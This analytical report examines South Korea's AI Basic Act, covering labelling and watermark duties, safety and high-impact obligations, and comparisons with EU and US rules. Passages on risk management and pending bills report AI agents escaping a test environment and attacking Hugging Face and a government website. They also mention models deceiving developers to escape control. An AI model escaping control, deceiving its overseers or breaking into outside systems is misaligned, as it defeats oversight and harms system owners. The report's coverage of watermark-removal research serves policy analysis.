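The Basic Act has no prohibited tier, but other Korean laws ban or restrict some uses of AI. Election law bans campaign deepfakes, criminal law bans sexual deepfakes, and data protection law restricts the use of biometric data. This approach works well for harms that legislators have already recognised and defined. It offers less protection against practices such as workplace emotion recognition, which the EU objects to in itself but which may be lawful under Korea's older statutes. A short list of bans aimed at such practices would address much of the civil society criticism without copying the EU's whole prohibited tier. The Assembly would have to amend the Act to add them, because neither the decree nor a guideline can create a prohibition that the Act does not authorise.

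## Notice and labelling duties for generative AI

The duties in Article 31 of the AI Basic Act probably affect more companies than the Act's other duties. Operators must tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, label what generative AI produces, and clearly disclose deepfakes. The enforcement decree and a science ministry guideline explain how to comply, but many companies still find the rules hard to apply. By late September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about Article 31, according to ETNews. A breach can lead to a fine, although the ministry has suspended fines during the grace period.

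### The three duties

Under Article 31(1), an operator whose product or service uses generative or high-impact AI must tell users so beforehand. The decree lets the operator do this in a contract or terms of use, in a manual, on packaging, on the screen, or on a sign where it offers the service. A chatbot company could therefore comply by putting a sentence in its terms of use, which few customers will read. Park doubts that such general disclosure meets the Act's requirement of prior notice. The ministry can reasonably answer that Article 31(4) leaves the method of notice to the decree. Park also considers the notice redundant where people already know that they are using AI, as most chatbot users do.

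Article 31(2) requires an operator that provides generative AI, or a product that uses it, to indicate that generative AI made the output. The duty covers text and program code as well as pictures, sound and video.

Article 31(3) sets a stricter rule for deepfakes. An operator that provides artificial sound, images or video that are difficult to distinguish from real ones must disclose that they are artificial in a way that users can clearly recognise. The rule does not cover text. The decree adds that the operator should consider its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances, so a service for older people might need larger lettering or a spoken notice.

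Article 31(3) applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Its wording covers a photorealistic picture of an imaginary kitchen as well as a fake video of a bank's chief executive. *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (정, 2026), a paper published by the start-up support body Startup Alliance, reports that companies worry about this breadth. It mentions camera filters and AI voices that make welfare calls as harmless services that the labelling rules might cover.

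Park calls the overlap between the second and third paragraphs a drafting error, but the decree gives the distinction a practical effect. Operators can use an invisible mark for ordinary output, but they must give deepfakes a label that people can see or hear. A company therefore has to decide whether each kind of output could pass for real, and the Act gives little guidance on borderline cases.

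### Exceptions for obvious, internal and artistic use

Article 23(4) of the decree lifts some or all of these duties when a service's name or screen makes its use of generative AI obvious, or when a company uses the AI only for internal tasks. The minister can add more exceptions by notice.

An app called "AI Portrait Maker" would be a good candidate for the first exception while a customer is using it. But once the customer downloads a portrait and sends it to someone else, the recipient no longer sees the app's name. The reason for the exception then largely disappears, so it would make sense to apply it to use inside a service but not to exported files. The decree does not make this distinction explicitly. It directs operators to consider the service name, the screen and the labels on the output together, and 정 reports that companies struggle to find worked examples. Companies tend to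 label too much because of this uncertainty.

The internal-use exception partly repeats the definition of an operator, which already excludes companies that only use AI tools in-house. Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explained at an August 2026 event reported by iNews24 that game studios' duties begin when they put generative AI into the game itself, for instance in characters that talk with players.

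It is less clear whether screenshots from such a game need a mark. Jung argued that requiring a watermark on every screenshot or recording would be excessive, because these functions only document play and a game mixes many images. He advised studios to give a general notice on a loading screen or in the terms and to keep internal records of their AI use. This advice is sensible, but it is a lawyer's interpretation, and under the ministry's guideline, AI output that leaves a service should generally carry a mark on the file itself.

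Article 31(3) still requires operators to disclose deepfakes in artistic or creative works, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the exhibition or enjoyment of the work. Shin & Kim explain that a video would normally need a visible indication throughout, whereas an artistic one could carry the notice at a different time from the main content, or in a form that viewers do not see.

The artistic exception is less useful to film studios than to companies whose own AI service delivers the creative work, such as a generator of music videos. In Shin & Kim's example, one company develops software that makes actors look younger, another offers it as a service to film-makers, a studio uses it, and a streaming platform shows the film. Only the developer and the service company have transparency duties, because the studio is a user and the platform just distributes the finished film.

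The treatment of tools that convert material from one form to another is also unsettled. Speech-to-text software, machine translation and software that reads books aloud to blind people may all use generative models, yet they mostly reproduce existing content. 정 suggests that the law should separate generation from conversion. That would be easy for subtitles but harder for synthetic speech, since the same technology can be used to read a novel aloud or to imitate a real person saying invented words.

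### A visible label or a machine-readable mark

The ministry published its transparency guideline on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations* records a revised version from 27 January. The guideline is more lenient on output that stays inside a service than on output that leaves it.

Inside a service, the operator can disclose the use of AI in the interface. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of a conversation or keep a logo on the screen. A game can label a character as AI or inform players when they log in. A program that helps people draft documents needs a logo and a notice before use, but no label on each passage it writes. Voice assistants do not have to repeat the notice with every request.

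When a customer downloads or shares the output, the operator must mark the output itself. The options depend on the format:

| Exported output | Label a person can perceive | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Statement at the head of the document | Metadata |
| Picture | Logo in the image | Digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on the screen or a notice at the start | Digital watermark or metadata |
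| Video deepfake | Logo throughout playback, unless the work is artistic | Not sufficient |
| Audio | Spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the name of the program that made the file. C2PA, a widely used metadata system, records a file's origin and editing history. A digital watermark changes the content itself, for example by making tiny changes to pixels that software can detect but people cannot see.

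For ordinary output, the operator can use the type of mark in either of the two right-hand columns. The Asia Business Daily's report on the guideline and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* both describe this choice, and Digital Today gives animated webtoons as an example of output that can carry an invisible mark. An operator that chooses the machine-readable mark must also state at least once, in text, by voice or in a similar way, that generative AI made the output. Under the guideline, the operator does this when the user downloads the file.

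The additional notice exists because people cannot read metadata. Without it, a customer could download a picture without learning that it carried a mark or that AI had made it. According to Park, the ministry included the notice in the decree because the chair of the Assembly's science committee told it to. Park sees no sound reason for the notice, because the person downloading the picture already knows where it came from.

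His objection is hard to answer for a tool that only generates pictures. The notice is more useful in an office program or photo editor, where people may not realise which functions rely on generative AI. In both cases, it doesn't help the people most likely to be deceived, who see the file later. They depend on a label in the picture or on software that reads the mark.

Companies complain that invisible marks are hardly worth using if they have to display a notice anyway, ETNews reported. A visible logo is simpler and leaves less room for legal argument. That is a poor incentive, because a watermark spread through a whole image can survive a crop that removes a logo from the corner. The ministry defends labels as "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*.

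### Following one picture from the model to a social network

Suppose a start-up in Seoul sells an illustration app built on an image model from a large US developer. The app sends each customer's request to the model through an API, a connection between the two companies' software, and displays the resulting picture.

The US developer is an operator because it provides AI in the Korean market, and the start-up is one because it uses the developer's model to offer a service. Article 31 does not specify which of them must do the labelling. Shin & Kim write that the duties apply to operators that ultimately deliver AI products to end users, which suggests that the start-up must do it. But in their film example, the duties apply to both the developer and the company serving the studios. The start-up's safest course is to label everything itself and require in its contract that the developer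 preserve or supply any invisible marks.

Before a customer first uses the app, the start-up must tell them that the app runs on generative AI. A line on the sign-up screen is enough. For pictures viewed inside the app, a logo in the interface is enough.

The customer now exports two pictures, a cartoon cat and a photorealistic image of a flooded Seoul subway station. For the cat, the start-up can put a visible logo in the image, or it can embed metadata or a watermark and display a message at download. People could mistake the subway picture for a photograph, so it needs a label they can recognise, and an invisible mark alone would break the rule.

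The customer then crops the logo out of the subway picture and posts it with the caption "this morning". The Act imposes no duty on the customer here. Siseop Shim, a ministry official, told reporters in January 2026 that people who use AI pictures, for example in webtoons, are not at fault even if they remove the watermark, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*. Shin & Kim likewise find no basis in the Act for penalising anyone other than an operator for removing a mark. Other laws might still apply, for instance if the picture were an election deepfake or an advertisement.

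The social network has no clear duty either. At a seminar in November 2026, Park Ji-yeon of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said the law does not clearly require platforms to preserve labels, ZDNet Korea reported. If compressing the upload deletes its metadata, the network does not breach Article 31. It would become an operator if it ran its own image generator, but only for the pictures that generator produced.

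The people who see the flooded station on their phones therefore get no warning, even though the start-up fulfilled its duty under the Act when it delivered a properly marked file. 정 asks whether the authorities should judge compliance at that first delivery, the stage that an operator can control. Doing so would be fair to operators. Either way, Article 31 regulates how pictures leave AI services and has little effect on how they spread.

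Responsibility is even harder to divide in public services. When a company builds a chatbot and a city offers it to residents, both could be considered the operator that delivers the service. Foreign companies must also decide whether to label output only for users in Korea and, if so, how to identify those users. 정 reports that unclear responsibility leads companies to choose the most cautious design, postpone features or leave them out of the Korean version.

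### How the EU and California divide the work

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It assigns different duties to providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. They must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. These marks must be effective, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible.

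Under EU law, deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without genuine human review. In *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요* (김, 2026), Jung Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, stresses that EU law does not let either kind of disclosure replace the other. Korea lets operators choose one kind for ordinary output.

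Under EU rules, the picture in the subway example would need an invisible mark in addition to any visible label. A news site or advertiser that published it would also have to disclose that it was a deepfake, whereas in Korea that publisher would only be a user and have no such duty. Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee notes in the same article that the EU similarly requires disclosure for films and advertisements when the audience sees the result. Article 50 does not cover private individuals. The customer who posted the picture for fun would have no duty under EU law either, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

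Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice can use its measures as evidence of compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are equally adequate. Under the code's first draft, from December 2025, providers were to combine several kinds of mark, since no single technique works for every format. In July 2026, the European Commission issued guidelines on who must do what. Under these guidelines, an AI agent that books, contracts or buys something should disclose at each main step that it is an AI and whom it represents, but Korea has no matching rule.

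The EU also allowed a transition period, but only for the machine-readable marks. Under the Digital Omnibus, providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, but the legislators chose the earlier date. New systems had to comply from August.

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 and in 2025 moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The Act covers companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It applies to pictures, video and audio, but not text. Companies must embed hidden information in this content that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label and offer a free tool that detects content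 made by their systems.

The law also regulates the relationship between a provider and the companies that license its system, which Korea leaves to private contracts. The provider must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If it learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The 2025 amendment extends the duties to large online platforms from January 2027. They will have to show users the provenance data they find in a file, and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

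| | Korea | EU Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible mark | Optional, with at least one notice | Required of providers | Required of large providers, except for text |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes, otherwise optional | Required of deployers for deepfakes and some text | Users must have the option |
| Social networks | No clear duty to keep marks | No duty to keep marks | Large platforms must show and keep data from 2027 |

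Of the three laws, only California's places duties on the social network where a file is posted. In the subway example, the network would have to show the file's metadata if the customer had left it in place. The law would not help with a screenshot, which is a new file without the original metadata. A watermark in the pixels might survive the screenshot, but the network would need a detector that recognises it.

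### The text watermarks of 2026

Plain text is the hardest output to mark, because people can copy the words without any attached label. The EU rule still covers it, and two leading US developers responded with text watermarks in 2026. Anthropic introduced one in August. In October, OpenAI announced TextGrain, which it planned to add within weeks to the output of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Google's Gemini already had a similar system, SynthID-Text.

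A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens are often suitable. To watermark the text, the developer uses a secret key to make some of these tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear.

In a simplified example, the key marks half of the possible tokens as favoured at each step. An ordinary text of 400 tokens will then contain about 200 favoured ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. If the watermark raises the count to 240, the text is four standard deviations above what chance predicts, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If an editor then replaces 100 tokens at random, the expected count falls to about 230, or three standard deviations above chance. A detector that requires 3.5 standard deviations to avoid false accusations would usually find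 the original and miss the edited version.

OpenAI's figures show that detection falls steeply when someone edits a watermarked text. Its detector recognises 92 per cent of watermarked texts that are 400 tokens long, but only 66 per cent after 10 per cent of the words are replaced with synonyms, and about 17 per cent after 25 per cent are replaced (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 앤트로픽 이어 AI 생성 텍스트에 워터마크…EU 먼저*). Short texts and mathematical formulas are also difficult, because they leave the model fewer choices. The watermark can therefore identify much of the text that people copy unchanged, but it will rarely identify a paragraph that someone has rewritten to hide its origin.

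The arrangements for TextGrain also show why an undivided duty is awkward. OpenAI switches the watermark off by default for companies that use its models through the API, so a start-up that builds a writing service on the API would receive unmarked text unless it turned the watermark on. OpenAI is offering its detection tool first to approved institutions and researchers, so most readers will not be able to check a text themselves.

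Reports differ on where Anthropic uses its watermark. 박 writes that it applies in the EU. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) describes a worldwide launch and reports the company's explanation that it had no durable way to limit the mark to EU users. Masnick is probably right, because he is responding to Anthropic's own account. In that case, Korean users of Claude already receive text with a mark designed for European law. A Korean operator could use such a mark for exported text, but would still need to give the notice in words.

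Masnick instead criticises the rule because he expects people to use detectors against writers who relied on AI only for editing. A watermark cannot show whether AI wrote an article or only corrected it. The EU's code does not require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spell-checked, but Anthropic marks it anyway, partly because separating these uses from others would be complicated. Masnick's concern about false accusations is reasonable, but his argument that deepfakes are not much of a problem is less convincing. South Korea's Assembly passed laws against sexual and election deepfakes because it concluded that they are a problem.

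### What research finds about marks and labels

Image watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested a program that alters the frequencies in an image that watermarks tend to occupy. It works without access to the detector or knowledge of how the particular watermark works. After the attack, detection of even the most resistant scheme fell to 43 per cent. Most people who repost a picture will not go to this trouble, so the result is more relevant to organised deception than to everyday copying.

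Even a label that stays attached may not change how people respond to a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

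That experiment tested arguments, which may be sound whoever wrote them, whereas a deepfake presents false evidence. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that the video was fake. The warning helped somewhat, but many participants still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

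Labels can also reduce trust in accurate material. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false.

These studies took place outside Korea and did not test the ministry's logos, but they weaken the case for putting the same label on everything. "Made with AI" does little to help viewers decide whether a claim is true, and a label on a harmful deepfake will not undo all the harm. 정 also raises the risk of "warning fatigue", in which people who see the same notice on every retouched photograph may ignore it on a fake video. Labels are easier to defend as a way to tell people where a picture came from, and machine-readable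 marks can help journalists and platforms trace it.

### The bills to split the duty or exempt minor edits

Two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling rules. One, introduced by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would require developers to add machine-readable marks and companies that build services on their models to add labels that users can recognise, as 안 reports. That bill was before the responsible committee in late September.

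The main argument for this division is that a developer can build a watermark into the process that creates an image or text, while a small company using the API may be unable to. A legal expert quoted by ETNews therefore considers it more efficient to place the duty on developers. The service company controls the screen that customers see. In the illustration app, each company would know its task, and the start-up would no longer have to guess whether the developer had already complied.

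Jung Won-jun would go further and require providers to supply detection tools and technical documents, and platforms to preserve marks and information about origin. Companies that follow a recognised standard would be presumed to comply. He warns that if Korean rules differ too much from international systems, exporters will have to develop and document everything twice.

정 worries about the cost to start-ups. A visible logo is often the cheapest way for a small company to comply, and a mandatory technical standard could favour large firms. 정 therefore opposes requiring both visible and invisible marks and would let operators choose. Ahn's bill may be less burdensome than this objection suggests, since a company that only uses someone else's model would not have to build the invisible mark. The bill would still be demanding for a start-up that develops its own model. It would also be hard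 to enforce for open-weight models, because people who download one can run it without the watermarking software.

The other bill, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues, would exempt AI that only assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially change the user's data or its meaning. According to ZDNet Korea, Kim argues that the present rule burdens normal creative work because it can cover colour correction, background generation and tidying up an image. He says he still wants to stop people from hiding their use of AI. His bill would also replace the vague term "artistic or creative work" with "cultural products", which an existing law on the cultural industries defines, and would require only the minimum disclosure for them.

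The exemption is close to one in Article 50 of the EU Act, and it would remove many pointless labels. Kang calls clearer exemptions the most urgent reform and suggests listing translation, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor changes of style. Background generation is a riskier example. Replacing a grey wall with a blue one is harmless, but putting a politician in front of a burning building changes what the picture appears to show. Because the bill's two conditions are alternatives, a company could argue that such an edit is "standard" even though it changes the meaning. The EU reduces this risk by applying its exemption only to the provider's invisible mark, so the deployer must still disclose a deepfake. The Assembly could add the same limit to Kim's bill.

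Neither bill would make social networks keep the marks on content they receive. Park Ji-yeon favours a separate law for that, since platforms distribute content whether or not they supply AI. The ministry is preparing its own reform, which centres on which companies the Act should cover. A study group has discussed the reform in 49 meetings since March 2026, and the ministry scheduled a public hearing for December.

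## Safety, high-impact and local-representative duties

Articles 32 to 36 of the AI Basic Act set out the duties beyond labelling. Operators of high-performance AI must manage its risks, suppliers of high-impact AI must plan for harm and have a person oversee the system, and larger foreign firms must appoint a representative in Korea. The Act also encourages, but does not require, an assessment of effects on basic rights. These duties apply to far fewer companies than the labelling rules do, and many of the details were still undecided in autumn 2026.

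### Risk management and incident reports for high-performance AI

Article 32 requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks from development through to operation, and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The operator must then submit the results to the science minister, according to ZDNet Korea. A developer might test whether a new model can break into a protected network, restrict that ability before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The developer does not need the minister's approval to release the model.

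The Act leaves the method of fulfilling Article 32 to a ministry notice, which would be binding, unlike the ministry's existing safety guideline. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) asked the ministry to postpone it. Its main reason was that the ministry's study group on reforming the Act had not finished and might change the computing threshold, which would force companies to rebuild their procedures. The concern about cost is fair, but Article 32 has applied since January, so a delay leaves developers with a binding duty and only non-binding advice on how to fulfil it.

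Under the draft, an operator would have to report a safety incident three times. The last report must explain the cause, the damage, what the operator has done about remaining risks and how it will prevent a repeat. The first Korean deadline is short by international standards:

| Rules | Deadlines for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| Korea, draft notice | 24 hours after learning of it; first response within 7 days of that report, and outcome within 15 days of it |
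| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days if someone may have died; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours |

BSA objects that companies cannot tell when the 24 hours for reporting an incident begin. The period could start when an operator suspects an incident, has good reason to believe it occurred, or confirms it, and these may fall on different days. BSA also considers the definition of an incident too vague. The draft covers cases in which a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights becomes real because an AI system fails, and basic rights under the Korean constitution include property, privacy and free choice of occupation. A company could therefore report trivial errors, or assess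 fewer risks to have less to report. BSA wants to limit reports to specific harms such as death, serious injury or large property losses.

An incident from July 2026 suggests that this limit would be too narrow. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face halted the attack but could not tell where it came from. OpenAI needed four more days to find that its own agents were responsible. Nobody died, and under BSA's definition the break-in might not count unless it caused heavy losses, but a regulator would want to know about it. BSA cites California as an example to follow, but California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception occurs outside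 a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The draft also has an odd result for companies that adapt someone else's model. It counts nearly all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, and gives the full set of duties to any operator whose "substantial modification" brings a model into the category. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so the developer has no duties under Article 32. A customer then adds 2 × 10^24 operations by fine-tuning it, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the change counts as substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the customer must assess risks across the model's whole life, although it knows little about the original training data.

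BSA reasonably wants to limit the customer's duty to the risks that the customer's own changes create. It also argues that the original developer should not automatically be responsible for what customers do later. But together, these proposals would leave nobody responsible for the dangers already in the original model. The ministry could avoid this by requiring the developer to share its test results with the customer.

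### The AI Safety Institute tests models but cannot stop them

The minister will need technical help to judge what developers submit. The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and has its legal basis in Article 12, is the obvious source. It has assessed the models in the government's programme to build domestic foundation models, and helped check AI services before Kakao and the National Assembly introduced them. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that scores from abroad are not enough because the same AI can get different safety results in English and Korean.

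Kim also said that the institute can neither license nor halt a release. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. It also has no guaranteed access to models before release. Kim said that companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to evaluate something, and that Korea will have to secure access through diplomacy and legislation. This is a serious weakness, because most of the models above the Korean threshold probably come from foreign developers.

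The institute had also kept its model evaluations private since its launch. ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that the institute would gradually start publishing them.

Funding also limits safety work. The government's 2027 budget plan contains 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, less than half of one per cent of the more than 6 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The ratio exaggerates the neglect because data centres cost more than evaluators. Still, Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator. The ministry promised safety measures for December. A working group of officials and private experts has been drafting a broader master plan since October, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026).

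### What suppliers of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 is easiest to follow with an example. A Seoul company sells software that screens job applicants and rejects some of them without human involvement, a use that the ministry's guideline treats as high-impact. The company must do the following:

- Draw up a risk management plan and follow it. The plan might include regular tests for bias against women or older applicants.
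- Prepare to explain results, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically possible.
- Adopt a plan to protect users, for instance a way to report errors and have them corrected.
- Have people manage and supervise the system, and post contact details for whoever is in charge.
- Keep documents that show what it has done.

A rejected job applicant may never receive an explanation of how the software ranks applicants. Under the ministry's reading, the "user" is the company that recruits with the software, and it can ask its supplier how the ranking works without telling the applicant. Article 3 states as a general principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but Article 34 gives the applicant no procedure for demanding one.

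Record keeping matters even for companies that conclude their AI is not high-impact. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, notes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the Act requires operators to review their systems before launch, so they need to be able to prove they did. A company should record which listed field it considered and why it thought the effect was not serious enough. Lee also advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusions and supporting documents. An approval screen with only a confirm button is poor evidence of human oversight, and Lee thinks it may even help show that the oversight was a formality.

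An operator counts as having met Article 34 if it has taken equivalent measures under another law and the enforcement decree recognises them. This helps most in fields with strict safety rules. Digital medical devices are the clearest candidate, since the Digital Medical Products Act already regulates them. The hiring company gains little, because Korea has no comparable approval system for recruitment software.

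The ministry's published guidelines on these duties are not binding. The Act allows the minister to publish more detailed measures for high-impact AI only as recommendations, so even a final notice on Article 34 would have less force than one on Article 32. In September 2026, Seoul Shinmun reported that the ministry was revising its high-impact guideline to clarify the duties on risk management and user protection. Companies that designed their compliance programmes in January may have to revise them.

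### Why the rights assessment is only encouraged

Article 35 covers assessments of how a high-impact system could affect people's basic rights. An operator would identify who might be affected and which rights are at stake, then plan how to prevent or repair any harm. The operator of the hiring software, for example, might check whether applicants with speech impairments do worse in automated video interviews.

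The Act requires operators only to "endeavor" to carry out this assessment, so an operator that makes no attempt faces little legal risk. The soft wording fits the ministry's general policy of "minimum regulation", which the International Trade Administration mentions in its guide for exporters. A practical argument for the wording is that a supplier often does not know its customers' applicants, patients or borrowers well enough to predict the effects, and an assessment done only as a formality would not help anyone.

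The main incentive to do an assessment is public purchasing, because state institutions that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products whose suppliers have done one. This may persuade a company that sells benefit-screening software to city governments, but it gives a company with only private customers no reason to pay for an assessment. Such a company may also worry that a frank assessment could be used against it in court.

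A supplier may not know whom its system will affect. The EU solves this problem by giving the impact assessment to deployers, which know whom they are dealing with. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. Korea could not simply copy this rule, because the ministry treats many deployers as protected users with no duties.

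### Foreign firms and their representatives

A foreign operator without an address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its total worldwide revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in Korea in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.

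A company with a popular free chatbot can meet the third test without earning anything in Korea. The second test covers medium-sized firms that few people would call big tech. Lee Su-kyung, a lawyer at Hwawoo and former media regulator, said at an event covered by iNews24 that this test sets the AI Basic Act apart from the games and data protection laws. According to the International Trade Administration, a smaller company may also need a representative once the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

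The representative submits the Article 32 results to the ministry, asks it to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures that Article 34 requires. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the violation as the foreign company's own. Lee Seung-hun, who chairs a game rating committee, warned at the same event that a "paper representative" would not work, because the person must understand the technology well enough to answer the ministry's questions. Kim Jong-il of Hwawoo recommended having one representative for AI, games and privacy law, which is sensible advice, although law firms sell this service.

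Neither the US guide nor the Hwawoo event named a company that has appointed a representative. Providers with a Korean office may not need one, so a short list of representatives would not prove that large firms are ignoring the rule. A public register at the ministry would show which companies have appointed representatives and whom injured users can contact.

### More documents in Europe, more publicity in the United States

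EU law requires more detailed evidence of safety than Article 34 does. According to Prabhakar and colleagues' summary, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. People must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must complete a formal conformity assessment before selling the system.

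Most providers in the EU's eight listed areas can carry out that assessment themselves, while independent bodies examine many regulated products and some biometric systems. In Korea, outside certification is voluntary, and Article 30 provides state support for it. EU and Korean rules on outside assessment therefore differ most for products such as medical devices and much less for hiring software.

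For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU requires testing, risk reduction, incident reports and protection against cyberattacks. Article 32 imposes similar duties but does not explicitly require securing the model against theft. The EU rules also cover more models because their computing threshold is lower.

California and New York rely more on public disclosure than Korea does. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers inside the company. Under the RAISE Act, developers will have to register with the state from 2027 and publish their safety policies, according to *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026). Journalists and researchers can then compare a company's promises with its conduct. In Korea, developers send their results to the minister, and Article 32 does not require publication. Publishing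 would add little work for developers, since the largest ones already have to write such documents for California.

### The 2026 bills on agents and high-risk models

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or making payments. An agent that manages a small firm's files and invoices and runs on a model below the Korean threshold will usually count only as generative AI. Its supplier must give notice and label the output, but the Act does not require the supplier to limit what the agent can delete or buy.

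A bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues introduced on 25 June 2026 would change that. Operators would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, 안 reports. Setting limits in advance could help with a problem that Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, described in ZDNet Korea in November. If a person checks only the finished work, the damage may already be done, but if a person must approve every step, there is little point in using an agent. Kim Myung-joo of the Safety Institute would set the limit at actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. The bill would be stronger with a similar rule and a requirement to log what the agent did.

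Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The state could designate a dangerous model even if it took less than 10^26 operations to train. The government would also have wide discretion, and developers could not tell in advance whether officials would consider their models dangerous. The bill would need clear criteria, and probably a power to test unreleased models, since officials can hardly designate a model they have not been able to examine.

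Two other bills cover the use of AI by public institutions and employers. Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party wants public institutions to carry out security reviews before they use AI, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would add AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel management to the high-impact list. But Jeon's bill would do little for workers if the law still treated their employer as only a user of AI.

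All four were at an early stage in August. Jeong advised the Assembly to study the effects of any new rule before adopting it, but some of the risks have already materialized. ZDNet Korea reported that the Australian government had disclosed that OpenAI told it in September about an agent breaking into a government website. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody had stopped the system. For agents, this was mostly because the technical means to stop them were missing. That supports rules that apply before release.

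### Compensation for people harmed by AI

The AI Basic Act gives injured people no claim for damages. Jeong criticised its thin provisions on compensation and on how developers and service companies should share responsibility, and called for a debate on linking the Act to existing liability law and insurance.

The usual reply is that existing law already covers these people. Under the Civil Act, anyone who negligently causes unlawful harm must pay for it, whether or not AI was involved. The Product Liability Act makes manufacturers liable for defective goods even without proof of negligence. Lawyers quoted in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야* (이, 2026) warned that an AI accident could lead to a large damages suit, and told companies to keep evidence that they had met their legal duties.

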